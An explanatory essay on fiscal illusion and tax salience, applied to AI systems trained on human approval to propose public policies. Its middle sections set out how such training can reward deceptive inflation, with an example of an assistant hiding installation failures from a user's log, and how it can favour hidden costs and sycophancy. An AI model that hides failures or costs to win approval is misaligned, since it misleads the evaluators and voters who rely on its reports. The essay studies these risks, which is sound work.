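# Fiscal illusion and AI systems trained to win approval for public policies

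## Fiscal illusion, tax visibility and training on approval

Fiscal illusion is the tendency of voters to systematically misjudge what government costs them or gives them. Economists have argued about it since the nineteenth century, mostly over whether taxes that few people notice allow governments to grow larger. Developers now train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by rewarding output that people prefer, and a few researchers have used votes to train systems that propose rules for sharing out money. If people more readily approve policies whose costs they do not see, such a system might drift towards proposing policies whose costs are hard to see.

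Suppose a country wants new clinics that would cost each household £300 a year. It could bill every household £300 each January. Or it could put a charge on wholesalers, who would pass it on, so that each household paid the same £300 through slightly higher prices for groceries, fuel and clothes. An AI system drafts both versions, voters choose between them, and training rewards the system for whichever version wins more votes. If many voters never connect their grocery prices with the clinics, the charge on wholesalers will tend to win, and training will make the system more likely to propose something similar next time.

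Mill considered nearly the same case in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). A tax that adds £5 a year to the price of a man's wine leaves him as badly off as a £5 income tax, because either way he gives up £5 of consumption. Mill did grant that the wine tax has one real advantage, which is that the drinker pays it when he is already paying for something and can choose when to do so.

That advantage affects what counts as misleading. A voter who knows that the clinics cost her £300 through shop prices, and likes paying that way, is not mistaken, but a voter who thinks the wholesalers are paying is. Here, a proposal is misleading when it wins approval that it would lose if people knew its full costs and who bears them. This test compares the approval a proposal gets with its informed approval, and it applies whether or not the system intends anything.

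The visibility of a tax, which economists call its salience, is how readily people notice the tax and take it into account. Finkelstein, in *E-ZTax* (2009), a study of road tolls, writes the tax that people perceive as δ₀ + δ₁τ, where τ is the tax they actually pay. With full salience, δ₀ is 0 and δ₁ is 1, so the perceived tax equals the actual tax. As salience falls, δ₁ falls, so the perceived tax responds less to changes in the actual tax. But δ₀ can rise or fall, so people who give a tax little attention may overestimate or underestimate it. Finkelstein also distinguishes salience when people buy from salience when they vote. The wholesalers' charge could go unnoticed by shoppers but still become notorious among voters if an opposition party campaigned on it.

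People can also notice a tax and still be wrong about its incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who hands over the money. *Fiscal Illusion and Fiscal Obfuscation* (Sanandaji and Wallace, 2011) reports a 2003 telephone survey of 1,009 Swedes. On average, respondents thought an ordinary worker paid 40 per cent of earnings in tax, while the paper's estimate was 63 per cent. Their average guess for the payroll tax that employers hand over was 30 per cent, close to the actual rate of 32.8. But 56 per cent called it a tax on the employer, and only 24 per cent called it mainly a tax on the employee. The 63 per cent estimate rests on the standard view, supported by Swedish estimates, that employees bear nearly all of a payroll tax through lower wages. If employers bore part of it, the gap would be smaller but probably still large, since about half the respondents put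 the worker's total tax between 30 and 39 per cent, close to the visible income tax alone.

### Where the idea comes from

The British economist J. R. McCulloch wrote in *Taxation and the Funding System* (1845) that dislike of paying direct taxes was "all but universal". According to Dollery and Worthington's *The Empirical Analysis of Fiscal Illusion* (1996), he also held that direct taxes impose a more obvious burden than indirect ones and that taxpayers misperceive both the costs and the benefits of government.

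Mill defined an indirect tax as one that the state demands from one person, expecting him to recover the money from another. He wrote that the Englishman knows a duty raises the price of his wine, but that this knowledge makes hardly any impression on him, and the public lets itself be "fleeced in the prices of commodities". Some reformers concluded that all taxes should be direct, so that anyone who votes for a war sees what it will cost him. Cabral and Hoxby (2012), in *The Hated Property Tax*, attribute this reasoning to Mill and credit him with coining "fiscal illusion", but in the chapter they quote, he is reporting other people's reasoning and the phrase does not appear. Mill thought the argument had some force but expected it to weaken as the public came to understand indirect taxes. He also used it to defend indirect taxes, arguing that if people hate visible taxes so much, a state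 with no other kind might fail to pay for schools and courts that would repay their cost many times over.

Amilcare Puviani, an Italian professor of public finance and socialist town councillor, turned such remarks into a theory in a 1903 book. He asked how a ruling group would arrange its taxes to raise a given revenue with the least resistance. Cabral and Hoxby pick out three of his answers that still matter: including a tax in a price, splitting it into pieces that the payer has to add up, and making it so complex that the payer has to find information and do calculations. The American economist James Buchanan described the others in a 1967 book chapter, now online as Econlib's *The Fiscal Illusion*. They include borrowing, inflation, calling a lasting programme temporary, collecting at happy moments such as a wedding or an inheritance, and choosing taxes whose final payer nobody can identify.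 Puviani thought that a tax included in a price becomes less visible over time, because buyers may notice the first rise and then stop thinking about it. He made a similar point about instalments, which Dell’Anno and De Rosa (2013) summarise in *The Relevance of the Theory of Fiscal Illusion* as payers being almost indifferent to sums below a certain size.

Cabral and Hoxby say that the government in Puviani's theory manipulates taxes intentionally. In Buchanan's reading, officials simply take the path of least resistance each time they need money, and the resulting pattern looks as if somebody had planned it. Buchanan's version applies rather well to machine learning, because a training procedure also moves in small steps towards whatever earns more reward, and the result can look like a scheme although nobody devised one.

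Few economists read Puviani before Buchanan adopted his idea of fiscal illusion, which changed in the process. *The Legacy of Puviani's Fiscal Illusion Between Misunderstanding and Late Rediscovery* (De Simone and di Maio, 2023) explains that Puviani developed the idea in an Italy where fewer than a fifth of men over 25 voted, and where he saw one class using the state at the expense of the others. Buchanan and his public choice school applied it to democracies. In Finkelstein's summary, they argue that citizens underestimate the price of public services, and that government exploits the mistake to grow beyond what informed citizens would want.

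The concept doesn't require that conclusion, though. The political economist Anthony Downs argued that voters overlook remote benefits even more than they overlook taxes, which would leave government too small. Buchanan also allowed for pessimistic illusions. Before American employers began to withhold income tax from wages, taxpayers paid the whole year's tax in one spring payment, and he thought this probably made government feel more expensive than it was. So the January bill for the clinics isn't a neutral test either, since it might lose the clinics votes that informed people would have given them. Buchanan also listed cases that went against Puviani. A tax system designed to create illusions would tax windfalls heavily, since lucky people mind the tax less, yet the United States taxed capital gains lightly and in 1964 made it easier to average income over several years. Among human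 legislators, at least, the desire to minimize resistance competes with other pressures.

### Why sensible people stay misinformed

A voter might have to spend an evening with her receipts and a tax table to find out how much of a year's shopping bill goes to the clinics, and her vote will almost certainly not decide the matter. Downs, whom Dollery and Worthington quote, concluded that it is rational for each citizen "to minimise his investment in political information", even though most might gain if everybody were well informed. Sanandaji and Wallace describe this as a collective-action problem, because a voter who informs herself does all the work while the whole electorate shares the benefit.

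Buchanan also distinguished illusion from irrationality. Irrational people choose inconsistently, so nobody can predict their choices. People under an illusion make the same choice each time they meet the same situation, until experience corrects them. This distinction matters for training because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of votes, whereas a mistake that most voters make in the same direction biases the results consistently, and a system trained on those results can learn the bias.

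### What the older studies measured

For most of the twentieth century, there was only weak evidence that hidden taxes change what governments do. Surveys of the research by the American economist Wallace Oates in 1988 and by Dollery and Worthington in 1996 both found mixed results. Researchers typically took a set of cities or states in a single year and related their spending to income, population and other ordinary causes. They then added a proxy for illusion and counted a significant coefficient on it, in the expected direction, as evidence that illusion affected spending. They tried five proxies: how complicated the revenue system was, how far revenue rose automatically with incomes, how much money came as grants from higher levels of government, how many residents rented their homes (and so never saw a property tax bill), and how much the government borrowed.

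Richard Wagner's 1976 study of 50 American cities became a model for later research. He measured the simplicity of each city's revenue system with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of revenue from each source. Four equal sources give 0.25 and a single source gives 1. Cities with less concentrated revenue spent more, and Wagner calculated that relying on a single source would cut spending by about a third. Two years later, Munley and Greene studied the same cities, controlled for population, and found no significant effect.

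Oates raised a more basic objection, that high spending might cause a complex tax system rather than result from it. A city that spends heavily may add new taxes because higher rates on the old ones would drive firms and residents away. Renters' support for spending may also have an explanation other than illusion. In St Louis, precincts with more renters cast more votes for extra spending, but the study of those votes concluded that the renters had voted rationally, given what they stood to gain.

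Cabral and Hoxby add that these studies usually assumed an indirect or fragmented tax was less salient, without checking what people believed. Lowery complains in *Electoral stress and revenue structures in the american states* that writers have at some point called nearly every source of state and local revenue illusory, which leaves the concept with little to explain. The older literature therefore shows at best a fragile association. Firmer evidence came later from settings where the way people paid changed and researchers could track the effects, such as electronic road tolls and property taxes that homeowners pay through their mortgage company.

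### Training on approval

Approval training rewards a model when people, or simulated people, prefer, approve of or vote for its output. The most common form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would pick. The reward model then scores new answers, and the developers adjust the original model to produce high-scoring answers more often. With the clinics, the request would be to propose a way to pay for them, and the choices would be votes.

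The reward records which proposal a voter chose but not why. One voter picks the charge on wholesalers because she finds it convenient to pay it as part of her shopping bill. Another picks it because he thinks it costs him nothing. Both votes have the same effect on the model. Unless something else in the training penalises the second voter's mistake, the model can earn as much reward for a proposal that voters misunderstand as for a good one.

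A system can produce such a misunderstanding through the design of a measure or through its description. Withholding is an example of design. Every figure on the payslip may be correct, but Buchanan thought that workers feel the cost less because the money never passes through their hands. He objected to the description of American Social Security as "insurance", which he argued led contributors to believe that their payments were building up towards their own pensions, when the money was going to people who had already retired. The Swedish payroll tax involves both design and description, since it is officially called the "employer's fee" and, according to Sanandaji and Wallace, does not appear on pay stubs.

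The difference affects what a safeguard can catch. A rule that a language model must make only true statements addresses false descriptions, but it would not catch the charge on wholesalers. The model could report accurately that wholesalers pay the charge and that prices will rise, and many voters would still fail to add up the small increases. A visible measure can mislead as well, if the January bill comes with a promise that it is for one year only and then arrives every year. A system that outputs only tax rates and payments can influence voters only through the policy's design. The system trained in Democratic AI, an experiment in which players voted on rules for redistributing money in a game, was roughly of this kind. A language model that writes the proposal and the case for it can influence voters through both the design and the description.

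The argument that approval training favours low-visibility taxes combines two separate bodies of evidence. Economists have studied how shoppers, drivers and voters respond to taxes that people designed. AI researchers have studied what models learn when votes or ratings supply the reward, usually on tasks unrelated to tax. Neither body of evidence shows that a model trained on approval would discover that voters overlook some taxes and choose those taxes when asked to raise money.

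## Why optimizing approval rewards hidden costs

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), argues that machine learning widens an existing gap between goals that can be measured fairly soon and goals that can't. Computers make trial and error far more powerful, but it only works on the first kind of goal. For example, somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. The same method can't be used to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement will show whether he decided well. Another of Christiano's examples is legislation "optimized to seem like it is addressing real problems".

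That essay is an informal argument. Five years later, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) modeled a closely related worry and proved a theorem about it. The model covers systems trained on human preferences in general and doesn't mention taxes, so applying it to taxes takes some interpretation.

### How appearances become the reward

In Lang and colleagues' running example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to a command. If the log doesn't mention the second of two packages, the user has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A visible failure lowers the reward by 5 points. A hidden failure is worse for the user by a further amount r, but the user suspects it only with probability p. The user therefore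 deducts p × (5 + r) when the package is missing from the log, and if that is less than 5, the assistant earns more by hiding a failure than by reporting it. In small experiments with a simulated user, Lang and colleagues found that the trained behaviour switched from hiding to reporting exactly at this threshold.

The general model has the same parts. The system does something that has a true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only some of it, assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened given what they saw, and takes the average value of those possibilities, weighted by the probabilities. This average is the perceived value. When the evaluator compares two options, the probability of picking the first is

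σ(β × (perceived value of the first − perceived value of the second)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability, and it gives one half when the difference is zero. The number β sets how closely choices follow perceived values. When β is near zero, the evaluator picks each option about half the time. As β grows large, the evaluator nearly always picks the option with the higher perceived value, even if the difference is slight.

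Standard RLHF uses the same formula but assumes that evaluators see everything. It infers the values that would explain their choices, but evaluators chose by perceived value. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward equals perceived value plus a constant if a given outcome always looks the same to the evaluator. Training then pushes the model towards whatever looks best. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that adjusts the model from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

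The outcome of a tax is everything the measure does, including every cost it eventually imposes. A voter might see only a leaflet, a payslip or a till receipt and have to guess the rest.

### A hidden tax that wins the vote

Suppose two measures each bring a household benefits worth £100. One uses a direct tax that voters notice in full, and the other uses a more expensive tax that they half notice.

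| | Direct tax | Hidden tax |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £100 | £100 |
| True cost | £90 | £120 |
| Attention weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost that voters notice | £90 | £60 |
| Perceived value | +£10 | +£40 |
| True value | +£10 | −£20 |

The hidden tax leads by £30 in perceived value. If β is 0.05, the formula gives σ(0.05 × 30) = σ(1.5), so the hidden tax wins about 82% of choices. If voters noticed the whole £120, the hidden tax would trail by £30 and win about 18%.

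A developer who had only the votes could work backwards from them. The natural logarithm of 82/18 is about 1.5, and dividing by 0.05 gives 30, so the learned reward puts the hidden tax £30 ahead of the direct one. This calculation does not use the true value of −£20.

The hidden tax could cost much more and still win more approval than the direct tax. If voters notice half of its cost, it wins at any cost below £180, even though at £170 it would leave the household £70 worse off than no measure at all. But the £120 version loses its lead once voters notice three quarters of the cost. The result depends heavily on the attention weight, which is invented here, though economists have measured it for several real taxes.

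The harder developers train a model, the more a lead in votes changes its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why language models come to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but their mathematics applies to any trait of an answer. In their idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), where k is the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model initially proposes the hidden tax 10% of the time and the direct tax otherwise, and the hidden tax leads by 1.5 in reward (the £30 multiplied by β). After training, it would propose the hidden tax 33% of the time at k = 1, 69% at k = 2 and 98% at k = 4.

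### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify failures by the mistakes evaluators make. An outcome's overestimation error is the amount by which its perceived value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its perceived value falls short of its true value. Either error is zero if there is no such gap. The researchers average both errors over everything the model does, then compare the results with those for some reference behaviour.

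A model shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average perceived value are both higher than the reference's. Compared with the direct tax as the reference, the hidden tax qualifies because voters overestimate its value by £60 instead of zero and perceive that value as £40 instead of £10. The definition does not require the model to intend anything.

In overjustification, the average underestimation error falls, but so does the true value. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. Explaining last week's work would take fifteen minutes, leaving the rest for planning. A student who spends the whole hour explaining it leaves the supervisor better informed but gets less out of the meeting. In tax policy, the equivalent is a cheap measure that voters suspect is expensive, so the model adds costly paperwork to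 show that it isn't.

Their Theorem 4.5 applies when a given outcome always looks the same to the evaluator and training has found the behaviour with the highest perceived value. If the truly best behaviour has a higher true value but a lower perceived value than this one, then the trained model must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best behaviour.

The proof follows mostly from the fact that perceived value always equals true value plus overestimation error minus underestimation error. A worse option can therefore look better than a good one only if evaluators overestimate it more or underestimate it less. A lemma in the appendix applies this to any pair of options, so it covers the two taxes even if a third measure would beat both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates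 the result as an inequality, in which a worse option can be rated higher only if its extra overestimate is at least as large as the true value lost. In the tax example, the extra overestimate is £60 and the loss is £30.

A designer can learn from the theorem which kinds of mistake to look for, but not how often they will happen or how much harm they will do. Overestimation isn't always harmful. If the hidden tax cost £85 instead of £120, voters would still overestimate the measure by £42.50, but it would be worth £15 to them and would be a better choice than the direct tax. Lang and colleagues give similar cases, in which training picks the best option even though evaluators overestimate it. Training still rewards hiding a cost, because doing so can make an option look better to evaluators.

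### Selecting among honest mistakes

Voters in the tax example all err in the same direction. Real voters may overestimate some obscure taxes and underestimate others, as Finkelstein's formula allows. These mistakes don't cancel if a system tries many proposals and keeps the one that looks best to voters, because the winner is likely to be one they overrate.

Suppose the true values of possible proposals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £20. Voters share an error about each proposal, which is zero on average, unrelated to the true value and also has a standard deviation of £20. Because true value and error vary equally, a proposal that looks £40 better than average is on average only £20 better. Half of the expected apparent advantage of the proposal that looks best is therefore error. This apparent advantage grows with the number of proposals, because the expected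 maximum of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2.

| Proposals tried | Winner's expected advantage, as perceived | Of which real | Of which error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £44 | £22 | £22 |
| 100 | £71 | £35 | £35 |
| 1,000 | £92 | £46 | £46 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Half of the winner's advantage is real here because the true values and the errors have equal variances. In general, the real share is the variance of true values divided by the variance of perceived values, as a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows. If the error had a standard deviation of £10, four fifths of the advantage would be real. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) likewise finds that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

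The middle columns also show that the winner's real advantage rises along with the error. A derivation in *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that, with normally distributed errors, the winner's true value keeps improving as the number of candidates grows. Voters who choose the best-looking of 1,000 proposals should still do better than voters who choose at random, although they get only about half of what they expected.

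Visible taxes are at a further disadvantage if people judge them more accurately than obscure ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same reasoning applies to ten equally good tax proposals if voters judge one of them, a direct tax, perfectly and are as likely to overrate as to underrate each of the nine obscure taxes. The direct tax comes first only if voters underrate all nine others, and the probability of that is 1 in 512. So approval can select against visible taxes even when voters, on average, neither overrate nor underrate any kind of tax. A direct tax that was clearly better than the other proposals would win more often.

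This can happen even with a single candidate proposal, if only approved proposals count. Suppose a measure would leave each household £20 worse off, and voters' shared error in valuing it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £20. The measure looks worthwhile only when voters overestimate it by more than £20, which happens about one time in six. A calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* puts their average overestimate at about £30 when the measure passes, so it looks like a gain of about £10.

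All of this depends on voters sharing their errors. If each voter's error has variance s², and the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the average error of k voters has variance s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and the standard deviation falls from £20 for one voter to 20p for the average of 10,000. If ρ is 0.25, it can't fall below £10 however many people vote, and 10,000 voters do about as well as four independent ones. Voters who read the same newspapers will probably misjudge many of the same taxes. Arbuzov points out that language models trained on the same data also share much of their bias, so a developer who replaces real voters with thousands of simulated ones may gain less accuracy than one would expect from the number.

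### Voters who allow for what they cannot see

The incentive disappears if evaluators correctly account for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that average perceived value equals average true value when the evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves, understands its environment and reasons perfectly about both. Such an evaluator could give accurate feedback without observing anything. Voters who knew that a "charge on wholesalers" from this model always costs £120, of which they notice £60, would add the other £60 to their estimate.

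Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Training makes them harder to meet because it changes the model's behavior, so voters who had worked out the old behavior would have to work out the new. Voters also have little motive to learn about taxes, as Downs described.

Voters' distrust changes the result only if it falls more heavily on taxes with hidden costs. If voters assume that every tax costs £30 more than it appears to, the direct tax falls from +£10 to −£20 and the hidden tax from +£40 to +£10. The hidden tax still leads by £30 and wins 82% of choices.

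Suppose a voter trusts the direct tax, but when she notices £60 of cost on a less familiar tax, she thinks the true cost is £120 with probability q and £60 otherwise. Her perceived value of the hidden tax is 40 − 60q, so she prefers the direct tax once q is above one half. An honest measure that really costs £60 looks the same to her. At q = 0.6 she values it at only £4 instead of its true £40, so it also loses to the direct tax. The model could make it win by adding audits and yearly statements that cost £20 and convince her that there is nothing more to pay. The measure's perceived and true values would then both be £20, enough to beat the direct tax, but the household would have given up £20 to settle a doubt. By Lang and colleagues' definition, this is overjustification. Some people would call the £20 a fair price for keeping voters informed, but the definition doesn't count informing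 voters as a benefit.

The software example has the same problem. If the user is suspicious enough, the assistant learns not to hide failures. But when the second installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after the first, a suspicious user will disapprove of stopping, because an unexplained silence might conceal an error. Training then produces an assistant that attempts the second installation anyway and shows the user the failure.

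### When the system cannot hide costs, or loses by it

A model that never varies the visibility of taxes can't learn to exploit it. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the model's starting probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. A legal rule that every measure must use the same kind of tax would prevent the model from varying visibility. Without such a rule, it is hard to be sure that a language model's starting probability is zero. The training pressure that raised the probability of proposing the hidden tax from 10% to 98% would raise it from 0.1% to about 29%.

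Another distortion remains even when all taxes are equally visible. Suppose voters notice half of every tax. A measure with a benefit of £100 and a cost of £150 then looks like a gain of £25, though it is a loss of £50. It wins more approval than a measure with a benefit of £30 and a cost of £20, which looks like a gain of £20 and is actually a gain of £10. The model can't drift towards hidden taxes here, but it can drift towards spending too much, as Buchanan and his school expected governments to do.

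Hiding a policy's costs can also lose more approval than it gains, for example if voters discover the costs and punish the policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common only if the trait is over-represented among high-reward answers, and otherwise can make it rarer. They tested reward models on factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's first answer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward models scored agreement higher than correction on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. By analogy, approval training might favour hidden taxes in some policy areas and visible ones in others.

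The learned reward follows the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a crushing defeat weighs much more than a narrow win, and the kind of tax that wins more votes can still have the lower average reward. For example, a model might propose ten hidden taxes equally often, with voters comparing each to the same direct tax. Nine of them win 60% of the vote, and the tenth, which has become a scandal, wins 1%. Hidden taxes get 54% of the votes overall, yet their average reward is slightly lower than the direct tax's. Very light training would therefore make hidden taxes a little rarer. Harder training would nearly eliminate the scandalous one and make the other nine more common. A system that at first seemed to be moving away from hidden taxes could end up proposing more of them.

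### What the model leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on what the system says about it. They mention, as a case outside their analysis, an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. A language model that writes the leaflet for its own tax proposal is in a similar position. It has more ways to influence perceived value than their model allows for, so the incentive is probably stronger, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Christiano expected this to get worse over time, with legislation eventually succeeding by damaging people's ability to see problems at all. In Lang and colleagues' model, by contrast, people interpret what they see the same way throughout training.

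Evaluators can also make mistakes about the future. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who can't see what a system did from those who mispredict the consequences, and notes that Lang and colleagues consider only value within the immediate interaction. A voter could read every clause of a government loan and still misjudge how repaying it will affect her taxes in ten years. If the system is trained on her vote today, her mistake affects the reward much as a hidden cost would.

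The choice rule is also a simplification, because it describes a single evaluator with fixed values who averages over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Voters also have different interests. If the hidden tax spared pensioners, part of its 82% might come from pensioners who understood it, and the tax would then lose fewer votes than the example suggests when the illusion was removed.

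Research on weak-to-strong generalization offers a possible counter-argument. Developers train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor was trying to judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes this as a hope that built-in tendencies of the learning process will lead the model to true value, even though the feedback reflects appearances. A reward model that already represented who bears a payroll tax might learn "good for the household" more easily than "looks good to someone who notices half the cost". But the second pattern predicts the votes better, and each additional vote for a hidden tax is more evidence for it. The tendency towards true value would have to outweigh many consistent mistakes.

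## Taxes that people notice less when they pay

Most measurements of the attention weight come from studies of shoppers rather than voters. Finkelstein's distinction between the two matters because they restrain a government in different ways. Shoppers who notice a tax buy less, so it raises less money, while voters who notice it may vote out the government that imposed it.

In theory, a less visible tax can end up either higher or lower. Hiding a tax may loosen both restraints on its rate, but it may also tighten them if people believe the tax is larger than it is. Suppose the political damage from a toll equals the square of the toll that voters think they pay. If they correctly see a $2 toll, raising it slightly does damage at a rate of 4 per dollar. Now suppose that voters notice only half of any change. If they think the toll is $1, the rate is 1 per dollar, so an increase does less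 damage than when they knew the toll. If they think it is $5, the rate is 5, so an increase does more damage. The effect on purchases also depends on whether people guess too high or too low.

### Shoppers and the sales tax

In most American shops, the price on the shelf leaves out the sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they hung an extra tag under the price of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. Each tag showed the shelf price and the total including the 7.375% tax. Shoppers who already counted the tax would have learned nothing from the tag, so they should have bought as much as before.

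Weekly sales in the average tagged category fell by 1.30 units, while sales of untagged toiletries nearby rose by 0.84. In two similar shops without the new tags, sales of the same two product groups hardly diverged. Combining these comparisons, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags cut sales by 2.20 units, or 7.6%.

Calculating an attention weight from this requires knowing how shoppers react to a price they notice. In these categories, a 1% price rise cut sales by about 1.59%, so a 7.375% tax that everyone noticed should cut them by about 11.7%. Revealing the tax produced 65% of that drop, so shoppers had apparently already been taking the other 35% of the tax into account, which gives an attention weight of 0.35.

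That figure is rough. Managers limited the trial to three weeks and to products that weren't big sellers, because they expected to lose revenue. When the researchers reran their analysis 4,725 times on combinations of shops, weeks and products without new tags, about 7% of the runs showed a fall in sales at least as large. The 750 unfamiliar tags might also have made some shoppers avoid the aisle.

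A second test, on beer, avoids the problem with the tags. American states charge an excise tax on beer that is included in the shelf price, and most also charge a sales tax at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed their beer excise taxes 131 times and their sales taxes 153 times. An excise increase that added 1% to the price cut beer consumption by 0.87%, while an equal sales tax increase cut it by only 0.20%. Part of the difference arises because a sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, which gives beer drinkers less reason to switch. Correcting for this raises the second figure to about 0.33%. Chetty and colleagues still found a gap when they measured changes over three years, so drinkers don't seem to start responding fully to the sales tax once they have had time to learn about it.

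Most shoppers knew about the tax. When a survey asked whether each of eight products was taxed, the typical shopper got seven right. These shoppers resemble Mill's wine drinker, who knew that the duty raised the price he paid but hardly felt it.

### How attention varies

*Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2016) gives a sharper estimate from a larger experiment. The researchers asked 2,998 American adults online for the highest shelf price they would pay for each of 20 household products. In the first round, participants faced no sales tax, their usual local tax or three times that tax. In the second, nobody faced any tax. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers gave some participants $20 and carried out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Someone who would pay $10 for an untaxed product should offer no more than about $9.26 if the shop will add 8%.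 If she offers $9.80, she has allowed for about a quarter of the tax.

On average, shoppers facing their usual local tax of about 7.3% allowed for about a quarter of it. They behaved as if the tax were about 1.8%, overlooking 5.5 percentage points. At three times the usual rate, or about 22%, with more money at stake, they allowed for just under half of the tax, but the amount they overlooked still rose to about 11 percentage points.

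An AI system rewarded for hiding costs would therefore gain by enlarging a hidden tax, though less than it would if attention stayed fixed. It might gain more by splitting the tax up, as Puviani suspected. If people counted only a quarter of each of three separate 7.3% taxes, they would overlook about 16.5 percentage points instead of 11. The experiment didn't test split taxes, but it found that people were less attentive to the tax on products they valued at under $5 than to the tax on products they valued more highly.

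People varied widely around these averages. Afterwards, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked those who had faced a tax whether they would have offered more without it. The 38% who said no had behaved as if the tax didn't exist. The 56% who said "maybe a little" had counted roughly half of it, and the 6% who said yes had counted nearly all of it.

The spread in attention can change the result of a majority vote. With the direct and hidden taxes of the previous section, a household prefers the hidden one if it notices less than three quarters of the cost. If every voter noticed half the cost and chose whichever tax looked better, the hidden tax would win every vote. If half the voters noticed all of the cost and half noticed none, the average attention weight would be the same but the vote would be a tie, so a designer who knew only the average could not predict the result.

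Participants, like the supermarket's customers, were well informed. Just over half knew their local tax rate exactly, and 85% were within one percentage point of it. Attention was higher among people with more financial literacy and lower among older people.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones left out the 29% of people who failed a question about which tax applied. Including them lowers the estimates but doesn't change the pattern. They also calculate that the earlier study's attention weight for the supermarket has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.7. For alcohol, the standard error is about 0.67, so those data support the direction of the effect but give almost no information about the weight.

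Other researchers have had mixed results on whether attention grows with the tax. Feldman, Goldin and Homonoff (2015) compared sales taxes of 8% and 22% in an experiment with 227 Princeton students and found no significant difference in attention, although their sample was too small to rule out the difference found online. Abeler and Jäger (2015) found that people underreacted to complicated changes in an experimental income tax whether the changes were large or small. But Hoopes and colleagues (2015) found that taxpayers were more attentive to information about capital gains when they had more to gain from it. Rosen (1976) found no sign of inattention, since people's working hours varied with tax rates much as they did with wages. Chetty and colleagues question Rosen's method, which compared different people at one time and so could confuse the effect of wages with other differences between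 them.

### Electronic tolls

These studies measure how shoppers behave. Finkelstein studied whether governments respond when a tax becomes less noticeable, using roads, bridges and tunnels that began to collect tolls electronically. Drivers who had paid in cash could now attach a transponder to the car and let the toll authority charge their account.

In 2007, she surveyed 214 people who had driven along the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. When she asked what toll they had paid, 62% of those with transponders first answered that they didn't know, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash. When pressed to guess, 85% of the transponder users were wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers. A 2004 telephone survey of people who regularly crossed the Hudson from New Jersey found a similar gap, so the Massachusetts drivers' unfamiliarity with the road can't be the whole explanation.

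Massachusetts transponder users who guessed the toll wrong overestimated it by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. Buchanan's school would predict underestimates. According to the theory, a less visible toll might be harder to raise when drivers overestimate it.

Finkelstein collected about fifty years of prices for each of 123 toll facilities, 87 of which adopted electronic collection between 1987 and 2005. Because they adopted it at different times, she could separate its effect from nationwide changes in tolls. Tolls rose by about 2% a year on average, and electronic collection added another 1.5 percentage points a year. After about 14 years, when the share of drivers paying electronically had levelled off at 60%, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been, though her simplest estimate is 17%.

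Most of the increase came from raising tolls more often. A toll authority normally had a 7.7% chance of raising its toll in a given year, and electronic collection nearly doubled that chance.

She also looked for signs that politicians had become less afraid of voters. With cash collection, tolls rose about 75% less in state election years than in other years. With electronic collection, she found no reliable election-year slowdown. This difference between cash and electronic collection is clear in years when only the state legislature faced election. In years when voters also chose a governor, the estimated difference is small and could easily be zero.

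Electronic collection might also have raised tolls in other ways. It saved drivers time, which could have made them willing to pay more. But tolls did not rise faster on roads where it spared drivers more stops, nor did they rise noticeably when a bridge halved the number of stops by collecting in one direction only. Construction projects didn't account for the increase either, and traffic, revenue and tolls did not change unusually just before a facility switched. Lower running costs would, if anything, let an authority with a fixed budget charge less. None of these factors would weaken the effect of election years on tolls.

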